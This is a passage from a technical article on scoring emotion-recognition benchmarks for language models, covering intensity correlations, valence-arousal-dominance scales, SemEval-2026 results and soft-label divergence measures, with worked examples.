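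Model A's ratings and the reference ratings both average 0.8. Each of the six texts with no emotion is 0.8 below the average in both lists, so it adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the numerator of the correlation, or 3.84 for all six. The other four texts add 5.76, for a total of 9.6. The denominator uses the sums of squared differences from the average, which are 11.6 for the reference and 9.6 for the model. The correlation is 9.6 ÷ √(11.6 × 9.6), or 0.91.

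A model that detects an emotion perfectly but always answers 2 when it is present can score higher the rarer the emotion is. Suppose that, of every four texts expressing the emotion, one has strength 1, two have strength 2 and one has strength 3. The model's correlation is 0.78 if 80 percent of all texts express the emotion, 0.91 if 40 percent do, as in the table, and 0.94 if 5 percent do. If every text expressed the emotion, the correlation would be undefined because the model would give every text the same answer.

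A high correlation is still not easy to get, because a model has to detect the emotion, and BRIGHTER's annotators disagreed more about whether an emotion was present than about how strong it was. But a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show whether a model judges strength well, which is the reason for asking for intensity instead of labels.

### Results from Track B and BRIGHTER

The team Pai came first in ten of the eleven languages in Track B, using much the same combination of five language models as it used for emotion labels. CSECU-Learners came first in Amharic, scoring 0.856 by fine-tuning a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, for that language.

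The table gives the results for the other ten languages. The middle column is the organisers' baseline, a small model fine-tuned on each language's training texts. The last column comes from the BRIGHTER paper, in which Muhammad and colleagues tested five large language models without fine-tuning them. All the scores are correlations and date from 2025.

| Language | Pai | Fine-tuned baseline | Best large model without fine-tuning |
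|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.62 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| English | 0.840 | 0.641 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Spanish (Latin American) | 0.808 | 0.726 | 0.61 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| Hausa | 0.770 | 0.270 | 0.39 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| German | 0.766 | 0.562 | 0.55 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| Romanian | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| Chinese | 0.722 | 0.405 | 0.52 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Portuguese (Brazilian) | 0.710 | 0.297 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
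| Ukrainian | 0.708 | 0.399 | 0.44 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.650 | 0.016 | 0.36 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |

It isn't clear which small model produced the baseline scores. In the competition paper, Muhammad and colleagues call it RoBERTa. The BRIGHTER paper gives matching scores for all ten languages but attributes them to RemBERT, a multilingual model from Google. The two sets of scores almost certainly come from the same tests, so they shouldn't count as separate findings.

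The baseline model, whichever it was, beat all five large models in Russian, English, Spanish and German, but lost in the other six languages. It learned almost nothing in Algerian Arabic, which has only 901 training texts, compared with 2,768 in English. The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline scored 0.557 in Romanian with 1,241 training texts, but only 0.297 in Brazilian Portuguese with 2,226.

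Muhammad and colleagues suggest that even the best teams reached only 0.65 in Algerian Arabic because the dataset is new and complex. Less reliable reference answers or a different mix of zeros and strengths would also lower the scores. For the same reasons, the correlations for Pai's system, 0.925 in Russian at the top of the table and 0.840 in English, don't show that it judged the strength of emotions better in Russian.

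For English, we can compare intensity with the label results for the same five models. Dolly-v2-12B came last on both, but the order of the other four changed:

| Model | Macro-F1 for labels | Correlation for intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Dolly-v2-12B | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Llama fell from first to fourth and Qwen rose from fourth to first, while Mixtral stayed ahead of DeepSeek. Llama may be good at detecting emotions but poor at judging their strength, or it may have detected them less well when the prompt asked for a number instead of a yes or no. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Differences of a point or two between the other models may be due to chance or the wording of the prompt.

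### Scoring presence and strength separately

A benchmark can avoid this confusion by reporting two scores for each emotion. The first is an F1 score for presence, which counts any rating above 0 as a yes. The second measures strength, using only texts that express the emotion according to the reference answer. For the invented models above, these scores show that Model A can't judge strength and Model B gives false alarms.

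For the four-class version of the 2018 task, the organisers also published a correlation that excluded tweets whose reference answer was "no emotion". The official ranking used the correlation for all tweets.

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring strength when the model misses an emotion, such as when the reference rating for anger is 3 and the model answers 0. Counting this as a three-point error penalises the model for the same mistake in both the detection and strength scores. If the benchmark leaves the text out, a model could improve its strength score by detecting only the most obvious anger. A reasonable compromise is to measure strength only on texts where the model detected the emotion and to report recall next to the result, so readers can see when a score is based on, for example, only 30 percent of the angry texts.

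Correlation and MAE are both useful for scoring intensity, because correlation shows whether the model puts the texts in the right order and MAE shows whether its scores are close to the reference scores. When an emotion is rare, either measure may be based on few texts. An emotion that appears in 5 percent of BRIGHTER's 2,767 English test texts leaves about 138 to score, and fewer once texts where the model missed the emotion are excluded.

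Rounding also makes BRIGHTER's reference answers less precise. If the builders rounded up, texts with average ratings of 1.2 and 2.0 have the same reference answer, while texts with averages of 2.0 and 2.2 have different ones. Researchers could avoid this by scoring intensity predictions against the unrounded averages.

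## Scoring valence, arousal and dominance ratings

Benchmarks can score a model's valence, arousal and dominance (VAD) ratings by how far they are from the average human ratings, or by how well they correlate with them. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders. The rating scale also matters, because an error of half a point is large on some scales and small on others.

### Converting between scales

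| Scale | Example | A rating a quarter of the way up | An error of a tenth of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | EmoBank | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 9 | SemEval-2026 Task 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 4 | SemEval-2026 Task 2 (valence) | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 1 | NRC VAD Lexicon, first version | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| −1 to 1 | NRC VAD Lexicon, second version | −0.5 | 0.2 |

To convert a rating, we keep its relative position between the two ends:

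**new rating = new minimum + (old rating − old minimum) × new range ÷ old range**

A valence of 2 on EmoBank's scale from 1 to 5 becomes 1 + (2 − 1) × 8 ÷ 4 = 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. This conversion changes the size of errors in proportion to the range, but correlations stay the same. *MMAFFBen* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from existing collections of text, images and video, converts VAD ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. It scores these ratings only by Pearson correlation, so the conversion doesn't affect the results.

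*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) converted human ratings of political speeches from a 0–10 scale to a 1–9 scale because most of the models tested can't produce "10" as a single token.

The formula matches the ends of two scales, but the points in between may still have different meanings. In EmoBank, a 3 means that someone feels much as usual, and the formula converts it to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first NRC lexicon, a word scores 0.5 if people chose it as the most positive of four words as often as they chose it as the least positive. If most of the other words were pleasant, a word with that score would be mildly pleasant too.

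Some adjustments do more than change the scale. For the video benchmark *E3mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) first measured each annotator's ratings relative to that person's own average and spread, so that people who favour high numbers wouldn't have more influence. They then converted all three scales back to 1–9 using one shared average, so valence, arousal and dominance were all centred on about the same number. The adjusted ratings show which videos are more exciting than others, but no longer whether the videos were exciting on the whole. This does no harm when a benchmark is scored by correlation, but it would make errors hard to interpret.

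### Measuring distance and pattern

Like the mean absolute error (MAE), root mean square error (RMSE) measures the distance between predicted and reference ratings, but it squares each distance before averaging, which gives large mistakes more weight:

**RMSE = √(average of (predicted − reference)²)**

Pearson correlation (r) ignores a model's level and spread, as with the intensity scores. The concordance correlation coefficient takes them into account:

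**concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of predictions + variance of references + (difference between their means)²)**

The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. The covariance is the average product of each text's predicted and reference deviations from their respective means, and is high when both ratings tend to be high or low on the same texts. Concordance reaches 1 only if every prediction equals its reference, and its absolute value never exceeds that of Pearson's r.

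Suppose five texts have reference valences of 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Answers | MAE | RMSE | r | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1.0, 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Model C | 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3, 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Always 3 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.85 | Undefined | 0 |

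Model A's ratings carry no information about these texts. It gives the most miserable one and the happiest one the same rating, 3.1. Model B puts all five texts in the right order with the right gaps between them, but each rating is 0.8 too low. Model A still has a lower MAE than Model B, and a program that always predicts 3 has a lower MAE than either model.

Model B does slightly better on RMSE, because squaring gives more weight to Model A's largest error, 1.3. If Model B's answers were 0.9 too low instead of 0.8, Model A would do better on RMSE as well.

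Model B's ratings follow the right pattern, but their average level is off, which lowers its concordance. The covariance and both variances are 0.72 and the means differ by 0.8, so the score is 1.44 ÷ (0.72 + 0.72 + 0.64), or 0.69. The score alone doesn't identify the problem, because a model with the right mean and spread but a correlation of 0.69 would get the same score.

The difference matters because adding a constant or rescaling the answers can easily correct the faults of Models B and C, but would not help Model A. With a few labelled texts, a researcher could discover that Model B needs 0.8 added to every answer, or that Model C's answers need to be twice as far from 3.

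The most useful measure depends on how the ratings will be used. A helpline that answers the unhappiest callers first needs only the right order, so Model B would work perfectly. If the helpline instead phoned everyone with a valence below 2, the reference ratings would select one person, Model B's ratings two, and Model A's none.

### Cautious answers on EmoBank

The same reversal occurs with real models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reports a test of four models on 2,000 EmoBank sentences, with 40 answers per sentence from each model. The prompts contained no solved examples.

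| Model | r, valence | r, arousal | r, dominance | MAE, all three scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.486 | 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.412 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.562 | 0.227 | 0.206 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.669 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.512 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.658 | 0.342 | 0.280 | 0.548 |

Qwen3-8B had the lowest error and the lowest correlation on all three scales. Its ratings stayed close to the middle, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the human ratings.

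If the human ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a program that ignored the text and always answered with the average rating for each scale would get an MAE of about 0.44 to 0.49. That is a lower error than that of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models that tracked valence best. Without a baseline like this, an MAE of 0.5 on EmoBank could look good.

It would be unfair to call Qwen's caution a trick, though. The average squared error depends on the model's spread as follows, where s stands for a standard deviation:

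**average squared error = (difference between means)² + s(reference)² + s(model)² − 2 × r × s(reference) × s(model)**

For a given correlation r, the error is lowest when the spread of the model's ratings is r times the spread of the reference ratings. A model with a correlation of 0.5 therefore minimizes its error by spreading its ratings half as widely as people do, which is roughly what Qwen did. A weather forecaster with little information similarly predicts temperatures near the seasonal average. The resulting low error is not evidence that Qwen recognizes emotion better than GPT-5.4-mini.

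The correlations for arousal and dominance are low for all four models. GPT-5.4-mini is well above the earlier estimate for one more human annotator on valence (0.49), but slightly below it on arousal (0.40) and dominance (0.36). Noise in the reference answers can't be the main reason the arousal and dominance correlations are low, because even with that noise they could reach almost 0.8.

The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to rate how the text "makes you feel as a reader", whereas EmoBank's annotators had to predict how people in general would react. But it is hard to see why that would hurt arousal more than valence.

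### Why words and images give higher scores

Other studies have found much closer agreement on arousal. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had several models repeat older psychology studies in which large groups of people rated single words or photographs. For words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. For one set of photographs, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.81.

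Arousal is still the weaker scale here, but 0.79 is more than twice GPT-5.4-mini's 0.342 on EmoBank. There are several possible reasons.

EmoBank averages ratings from only a handful of people per sentence, so its averages are less reliable than those from a large group. But correcting for the estimated noise in EmoBank raises GPT-5.4-mini's arousal correlation only from 0.34 to about 0.43. Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain the gap either, because both studies averaged each model's ratings (Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times).

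A narrow range of ratings lowers a model's correlation with them, just as it lowers agreement between human raters. Suppose a model's answers equal the reference ratings plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the reference ratings have a standard deviation of 2, as they might for a list with words like "funeral" and "banquet", the correlation is 0.89. If their standard deviation is 0.5, as it might be for sentences from travel guides, the correlation is 0.45, even though the model is equally accurate. Many EmoBank sentences are close to neutral, so their narrow range probably explains much of the gap.

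A sentence taken from a novel or a news report leaves out what came before it and how someone might have said it. Licht's analysis of speeches from the Canadian House of Commons suggests that this missing information matters much more for arousal than for valence. One group rated 627 speech segments from transcripts, and another rated them from video. The groups' average ratings correlated at 0.711 for how positive the speaker was, but only 0.119 for arousal. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, so the readers and viewers seem to have been judging different things.

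EmoBank's annotators read the same isolated sentences as the models, so the lack of voices and faces can't directly explain why their ratings differ. The effect is more likely indirect. If the text contains few signs of arousal, annotators have to imagine the rest, and a model's rating may not match what they imagine.

The studies also used different models and prompts. The prompt for words included the instruction to "use the full range of the scale", which would discourage answers as cautious as Qwen's. The models may also have been trained on the published word ratings. A fairer comparison would test the same model on words and sentences that cover an equally wide range of arousal and have equally reliable human ratings.

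On every scale, GPT-4o's 20 sets of ratings also varied less on each item than the ratings of different people did, a difference that the high correlations don't show. Twenty runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for 20 annotators if a researcher wants to know how much people disagree.

### Why dominance is the hardest scale

E3mo-Bench is one of the few recent benchmarks that include dominance. For some of its 2,524 videos, the model judges the emotion that a person on screen expresses, and for the rest, the emotion that the scene evokes in a viewer. Fifteen people rated 383 of the videos for valence, arousal and dominance. The table shows how reliable their average ratings were, the highest correlation that this reliability would allow, and two results for evoked emotion.

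| Scale | Reliability of the human average | Highest correlation a model could expect | Qwen3-Omni | Committee of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Arousal | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dominance | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Human raters agreed least about dominance. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, the dominance ratings would need about 95 raters instead of 15 to be as reliable as the valence ratings.

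Models may have difficulty with dominance partly because the question is more ambiguous. A viewer watching a lion chase a zebra could feel powerless on the zebra's behalf, powerful with the lion, or safe as an onlooker, though most viewers would agree that the chase is exciting. Gao and colleagues attribute the models' difficulties to the abstract nature of dominance, which requires judging who has control.

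The committee's results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the reference answers. It reached about four-fifths of the highest expected correlation on all three scales, though this comparison is rough because the reliability figures combine expressed and evoked emotion. Models also have trouble with dominance itself. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest individual model overall, reached only about half of the highest expected correlation on that scale, and another model, InteractiveOmni, had a correlation of only 0.09 for evoked dominance.

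The committee of five models compares videos in pairs instead of rating each one directly. For each pair, every model picks the video that is higher on one scale or marks the two as similar. A program weights the votes by how well each model did on a set of test pairs, then finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons. Fourteen videos with fixed human ratings keep the results on the 1–9 scale. The method helps most on dominance, possibly because comparing two videos doesn't require interpreting a particular score, such as a 6.

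Gao and colleagues used a similar method to collect human judgments for the other 2,141 videos. Their formula assumes that people order two videos correctly more often when the videos' scores are further apart. At its starting settings, if two videos differ by 2 points, a reliable annotator has about an 82 percent chance of choosing the higher one, an 11 percent chance of calling them similar and an 8 percent chance of choosing the lower one. When they tested the method on videos with known ratings, the recovered scores correlated at 0.90 with the originals. However, that test covered valence for expressed emotion, where people agree well, so it is weak evidence about dominance.

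For sentences, dominance isn't clearly harder to predict than arousal. GPT-5.4-mini's correlations on EmoBank were almost the same for the two, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better on dominance.

Both SemEval-2026 tasks leave out dominance. This reduces the rating work by a third and avoids the least reliable ratings, but valence and arousal alone can't distinguish a distressed tenant who feels in control and is changing the locks from one who feels powerless and lies awake listening for a key.

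### SemEval-2026 Task 3: ratings for parts of a text

In the simplest version of Task 3, which asks for the valence and arousal expressed towards one thing in a text, Yu and colleagues combine both errors into one RMSE:

**RMSE = √(average of (valence error² + arousal error²))**

Because the formula adds the two squared errors without dividing by two, a model that is always off by 1 point on both scales scores 1.41. The table shows the results for five of the datasets. Kimi K2 Thinking was given one solved example, while the organisers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset's training texts.

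| Texts | Best system (team) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company reports | 0.48 (HUS@NLP-VNU) | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Japanese hotel reviews | 0.56 (TeleAI) | 1.76 | 2.29 |
| English restaurant reviews | 1.10 (LogSigma) | 2.15 | 2.64 |
| English laptop reviews | 1.24 (LogSigma) | 2.19 | 2.81 |
| Tatar restaurant reviews | 1.53 (PAI) | 1.94 | 2.64 |

A program that always predicts the average rating gets a low RMSE on a dataset whose ratings vary little, so the differences between rows don't show that Chinese reports are easier to understand than English reviews. Each row would need that program's score for comparison.

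The winning systems were all trained on the task's data, which seems to matter a great deal. In *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, Wu, Rusnachenko and Liang (2026) compared a small fine-tuned model, XLM-RoBERTa, with three large models given six examples each. On labelled texts held out from the training data, the small model's RMSE for English laptop reviews was 1.11, compared with 1.62 for Llama-3-70B, 1.70 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.97 for GPT-5.2. For Chinese restaurant reviews, its RMSE was 0.67, compared with 1.73 for GPT-5.2, the best of the large models.

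Wu and colleagues suggest that six examples are too few for a model to learn how ratings are distributed in a particular dataset. If so, GPT-5.2 may resemble Model B, ordering the reviews sensibly but rating them too high or too low overall. It may also have misjudged the order. RMSE alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but adding a correlation could.

A drawback of fine-tuning is that the model's answers tended towards the average ratings in its training data. The English training texts are mostly positive and excited, with averages of about 6.1 for valence and 6.8 for arousal. One reviewer recommended skipping a restaurant and going down the street for "insanely good coffee". The reference valence was 2.88 for the restaurant and 8.38 for the coffee, but the model predicted 7.38 and 7.43 respectively. On English restaurant reviews, the model was less accurate for negative opinions,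 with an RMSE of 2.43 where the reference valence was below 3 and 1.09 where it was 7 or higher.

Wu and colleagues also found larger errors for valence than for arousal in four of five datasets (1.25 and 0.75 for English laptop reviews, for example). This looks like the opposite of the EmoBank results, where models predicted valence much better than arousal. Wu and colleagues suggest that arousal is easier to predict because exclamation marks and words like "extremely" signal it. Alternatively, the arousal ratings may vary less, which would keep the errors small even if the model were poor at distinguishing high-arousal reviews from low-arousal ones. Comparing each error with the spread of the ratings on that scale would help to test this.

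### A combined score that barely counts the ratings

In the harder versions of Task 3, a model has to find the relevant parts of the text as well as rate them. For "Service at the bar was a little slow", it should return "Service", "a little slow", a valence of 4.10 and an arousal of 4.30. In the hardest version, it also has to pick a category, such as drinks quality.

Yu and colleagues score these answers with continuous F1 (cF1), which reduces the credit for a correct answer according to the error in its ratings:

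**credit = 1 − √(valence error² + arousal error²) ÷ √128**

The distance between opposite corners of the scales is the square root of 128, about 11.3. If the words or the category don't match exactly, the credit is 0. Recall is the total credit divided by the number of reference answers, and precision is the total credit divided by the number of predictions. cF1 combines the two like an ordinary F1 score.

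An error of 1 point on both scales lowers the score by only 0.125. A model that always answers 5 for both is never off by more than 4 points on either, so it always gets at least half the credit. If the reference answer is 7 and 7, it scores 0.75.

The organisers' own worked example shows how little the ratings matter. A model makes four predictions for a text with three reference answers.

| Prediction | Reference answer | Credit | Credit if both ratings were 5 |
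|---|---|---|---|
| food, good, 8 and 8 | food, good, 7 and 7 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| soup, spicy, 7.5 and 7.5 | soup, spicy, 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| staff, friendly, 7 and 7 | staff, always friendly, 7.5 and 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| staff, good, 7 and 7 | None | 0 | 0 |

The total credit is 1.375, which gives a cF1 of 0.39. If the model had ignored the emotion and given 5 for every rating, its cF1 would have been 0.45. Perfect ratings would have given a cF1 of only 0.57, because the model left out the word "always" in one answer and invented another answer.

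Results from the competition fit this pattern. The team Takoyaki had the best scores for English reviews in both of the harder versions, using Gemini 3.0 Pro with similar training examples in the prompt. When the task also required a category, the team's score fell from 0.70 to 0.65 for restaurants but from 0.64 to 0.42 for laptops. Each laptop category pairs one of 22 kinds of thing with one of nine attributes, while restaurant categories use only six kinds of thing and five attributes. The larger drop for laptops is therefore probably due more to the difficulty of choosing a category than to the difficulty of judging emotion.

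Reporting an ordinary F1 for the extracted words and a separate error for the ratings would avoid the problem. cF1 could also give the ratings more weight if it compared each error with the error of a constant guess instead of the largest possible error.

### SemEval-2026 Task 2: differences between people and changes within them

Task 2 uses people's ratings of their own feelings, collected over time. The training data contain 2,764 entries from 137 service-industry workers, half of whom wrote 14 or fewer. An ordinary correlation over all entries would combine how well a model distinguishes cheerful people from gloomy ones with how well it distinguishes one person's good days from their bad ones.

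Suppose Ana rates her valence as 3, 4, 3 and 4 on four days, and Ben rates his as 0, 1, 0 and 1. A model that predicts 3.5 for every entry by Ana and 0.5 for every entry by Ben has a correlation of 0.95 with the eight ratings. But it detects no changes in how either of them feels, so a therapist couldn't use it to see when Ben was getting worse.

The task therefore has a between-user score for differences among people and a within-user score for changes in the same person. The official composite combines them using Fisher's z, a formula that stretches out correlations near 1 before averaging:

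**z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))**

If a model scored 0.9 between users and 0.3 within users, and both counted equally, the composite would be 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.60. A model can therefore get a respectable composite while tracking individuals poorly, so the within-user score is the relevant one for mood changes.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues ranked first of 25 teams with a system that used GPT-5. Its composite correlations were 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simple BERT baseline. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.595 for valence, which runs from 0 to 4, and 0.345 for arousal, which runs from 0 to 2. Relative to those ranges, the arousal error was slightly larger, at 17 percent compared with 15 percent for valence.

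The system had GPT-5 choose from 15 phrases, such as "Very sad" or "Somewhat lively", and used a table to convert each phrase into valence and arousal values. In tests with a different model, this worked about as well as asking for numbers or slightly better.

For people who appeared in the training data, the prompt included their earlier entries and ratings. One person wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and gave a valence of 2, the middle of the scale. In development tests, a model without that person's history predicted 4, while one with the history predicted 2. The second prediction matches the person's own rating, but the model may only have learned that this person tends to choose 2. Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that the strong arousal result came largely from people whose earlier entries were available.

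Another part of Task 2 asks systems to predict how a person's ratings will change by the next entry. The text was of little use for this. In development tests, the winning team's best models used only past ratings and a set of learned numbers for each person. On the test data, the team's final system had correlations of 0.675 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. A baseline that used only the person's previous rating had correlations of 0.615 and 0.670, but its MAE for arousal was lower (0.638 compared with 0.689).

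The previous rating predicts changes so well partly because the scale has ends. Valence can't go above 4 or below 0, so someone who has just reported a 4 can only stay there or go down. Unusual days in the middle of the scale also tend to be followed by more typical ones. A forecast can therefore correlate above 0.6 with the actual changes without using anything the person wrote.

The forecasting test set had only 46 cases. With so few, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.81, so the winning system's lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance.

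## Scoring a model against the spread of human answers

The formulas so far compare a model with one reference answer per item, so annotators who gave a different answer don't affect the score. If six out of ten readers think the tenant is mainly angry and four think the tenant is mainly afraid, a model that answers "anger" is marked correct. Some researchers prefer to score the model against all ten answers.

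Barbara Plank called such differences "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which argues that evaluation should go beyond single labels. The four readers who chose fear may have good reasons, and a benchmark that ignores them scores a debatable text as if it had one clear answer. Predicting disagreement is also useful in practice, because a model that can do it could pass doubtful cases to a person, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

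### Soft labels, entropy and divergence

The hard label for the tenant's message is the single combined answer, "anger". The soft label keeps the share of each answer, 60 percent anger and 40 percent fear.

Entropy measures how spread out the shares are:

**entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)**

Here p is the share for one emotion, and Σ means summing over all emotions. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same emotion, 1 if people split evenly between two, and 2 if they split evenly among four.

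Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are. We average the two sets and calculate how much more spread out the result is than the sets themselves:

**divergence = entropy of the average − average of the two entropies**

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no emotion in common. The table compares three invented models with the ten readers.

| | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Entropy | Divergence from the readers |
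|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.97 | |
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model C | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.40 |

For Model B, the average of the two sets is 80 percent anger and 20 percent fear, which has an entropy of 0.722. The separate entropies, 0.971 and 0, average 0.485, so the divergence is 0.24.

All three models have anger as their top answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Model C has the same entropy as the readers but gives probability to the wrong emotion. Researchers therefore often report both the divergence and the correlation between human and model entropy across many texts. The entropy correlation is high if a model's entropy is highest on the texts people disagree about most, even if the model gives probability to the wrong emotions.

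Divergence can be low even when a model's error is large. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people split evenly between two answers and a model predicts 20 and 80 percent. The prediction is off by 30 percentage points, but the divergence is only 0.07. Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, which adds up the smaller of the human and model shares for each answer. In their example it is 0.7, which means the model got 70 percent of the human answers right.

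Soft accuracy is easier to interpret, but it gives Models B and C the same score of 0.6, although B only omits a reading and C also adds one that no annotator gave. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

### Four models and 2,000 Reddit comments

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* compares GoEmotions annotators with the same four models used in the EmoBank test of cautious and bolder models. It uses 500 comments on which all annotators picked the same emotion, 1,000 with partial agreement and 500 on which no two annotators shared a label. The human soft labels come from the three to five people who rated each comment.

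As in the EmoBank test, each model gave 40 answers per text, ten at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are). The researchers used the share of answers that named each emotion as the model's soft label. For comparison, they included a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions that gives probabilities directly.

| Model | Average divergence | Divergence where all annotators agreed | Divergence where no two agreed | Entropy correlation |
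|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.10 | – | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.567 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.654 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.644 | 0.204 |

The four zero-shot models were much further from the annotators than RoBERTa was, and their uncertainty was only weakly related to human disagreement. The differences among their entropy correlations were well within the margin of error.

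The sample has much larger shares of clear-cut and contested comments than GoEmotions as a whole, where 80 percent of comments show partial agreement. Weighting the three groups by their frequencies in the full dataset changes each zero-shot model's average divergence by only 0.01 or less.

The researchers also tried recalibration, which means adjusting a model's shares afterwards with the help of comments whose human answers are known. They tested three methods, each time fitting the adjustment on four-fifths of the comments and measuring the result on the rest:

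- **Temperature scaling** makes all the shares more even or more uneven by a single factor.
- **Bias correction** subtracts each emotion's average excess. If a model names disapproval 18 percentage points too often, its share for disapproval drops by 18 points.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a separate curve for each emotion to convert the model's share into a likely human share. A higher model share can never become a lower human one.

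Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models. It cut divergence by 14 percent for Llama and by 12 percent for both GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, although more than a third of the comments showed no improvement. For Qwen, both isotonic regression and bias correction made the fit worse, and temperature scaling improved it by less than 1 percent. No recalibrated model's divergence fell below 0.449, which is still far above RoBERTa's 0.299.

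### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the divergence may come from differences in the instructions. GoEmotions annotators had to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about, but the models were prompted to "select ALL that apply". Suppose every annotator chooses annoyance, and a model answers "annoyance, anger, disapproval" all 40 times. When the model's shares are scaled to add up to 100 percent, each emotion gets a third. The divergence is then 0.46, about as high as Qwen's average, even though every model answer included annoyance.

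The published label rates fit this explanation. Summed over all 28 labels, the models' rates exceeded the human rates by 0.12 labels per answer for Qwen, 0.57 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.76 for Claude and 1.00 for Llama. The two models with the lowest divergence also gave the fewest labels. Qwen's lead is therefore weak evidence of how well it understands emotion. The researchers attribute the lead to caution, since Qwen answered "neutral" 16 percentage points more often than people did.

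Answers that name several emotions also distort entropy. If every annotator ticks both anger and disgust, the shares are 50 percent each and the entropy is 1, exactly as if half had ticked only anger and half only disgust. Kurniawan and colleagues avoid this by treating each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question. Anger and disgust then each have a share of 100 percent and an entropy of 0, which is correct because nobody disagreed.

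Three to five annotators are also too few to show how people in general would answer. Suppose the whole population would split evenly among four emotions for a comment, and three annotators each choose one. A model that predicted the true shares exactly would still have an average divergence of about 0.27 from those three answers. Most comments are less ambiguous, but the lowest divergence a model could reach must still be well above 0, and RoBERTa's 0.299 may be closer to that minimum than it appears.

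The same noise limits entropy correlations, because three people who give one label each can produce only three different entropy values. But the noise was the same for every model, so it can't explain why RoBERTa's entropy correlation was twice as high as the others'.

However, RoBERTa may have had an unfair advantage. SamLowe, in *roberta-base-go_emotions*, describes training the model on more than 40,000 GoEmotions comments, and the 2,000 test comments seem to come from the whole dataset. The 500 most contested test comments weren't in the training data, because the standard version of *GoEmotions* leaves such comments out. But 80 percent of the comments in the standard version were used for training, so if the other 1,500 test comments are a random selection from it, about 1,200 of them were in RoBERTa's training data, along with their labels.

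These would include about 400 of the 500 comments with full agreement, where RoBERTa's divergence was just 0.10. Scoring it only on comments from the official test set would show how much this helped. How the researchers converted its output is also worth checking, because SamLowe describes 28 separate probabilities, which need not add up to 100 percent.

The biggest problem, as with GPT-4o's 20 sets of ratings, is that repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from many people. How much a model's answers vary depends on its settings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen's divergence from 0.547 to 0.454, although this gave the model no new information about the annotators. The researchers acknowledge that temperature differs from human disagreement, and use the samples only to estimate the model's own distribution.

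### Asking a model to predict disagreement

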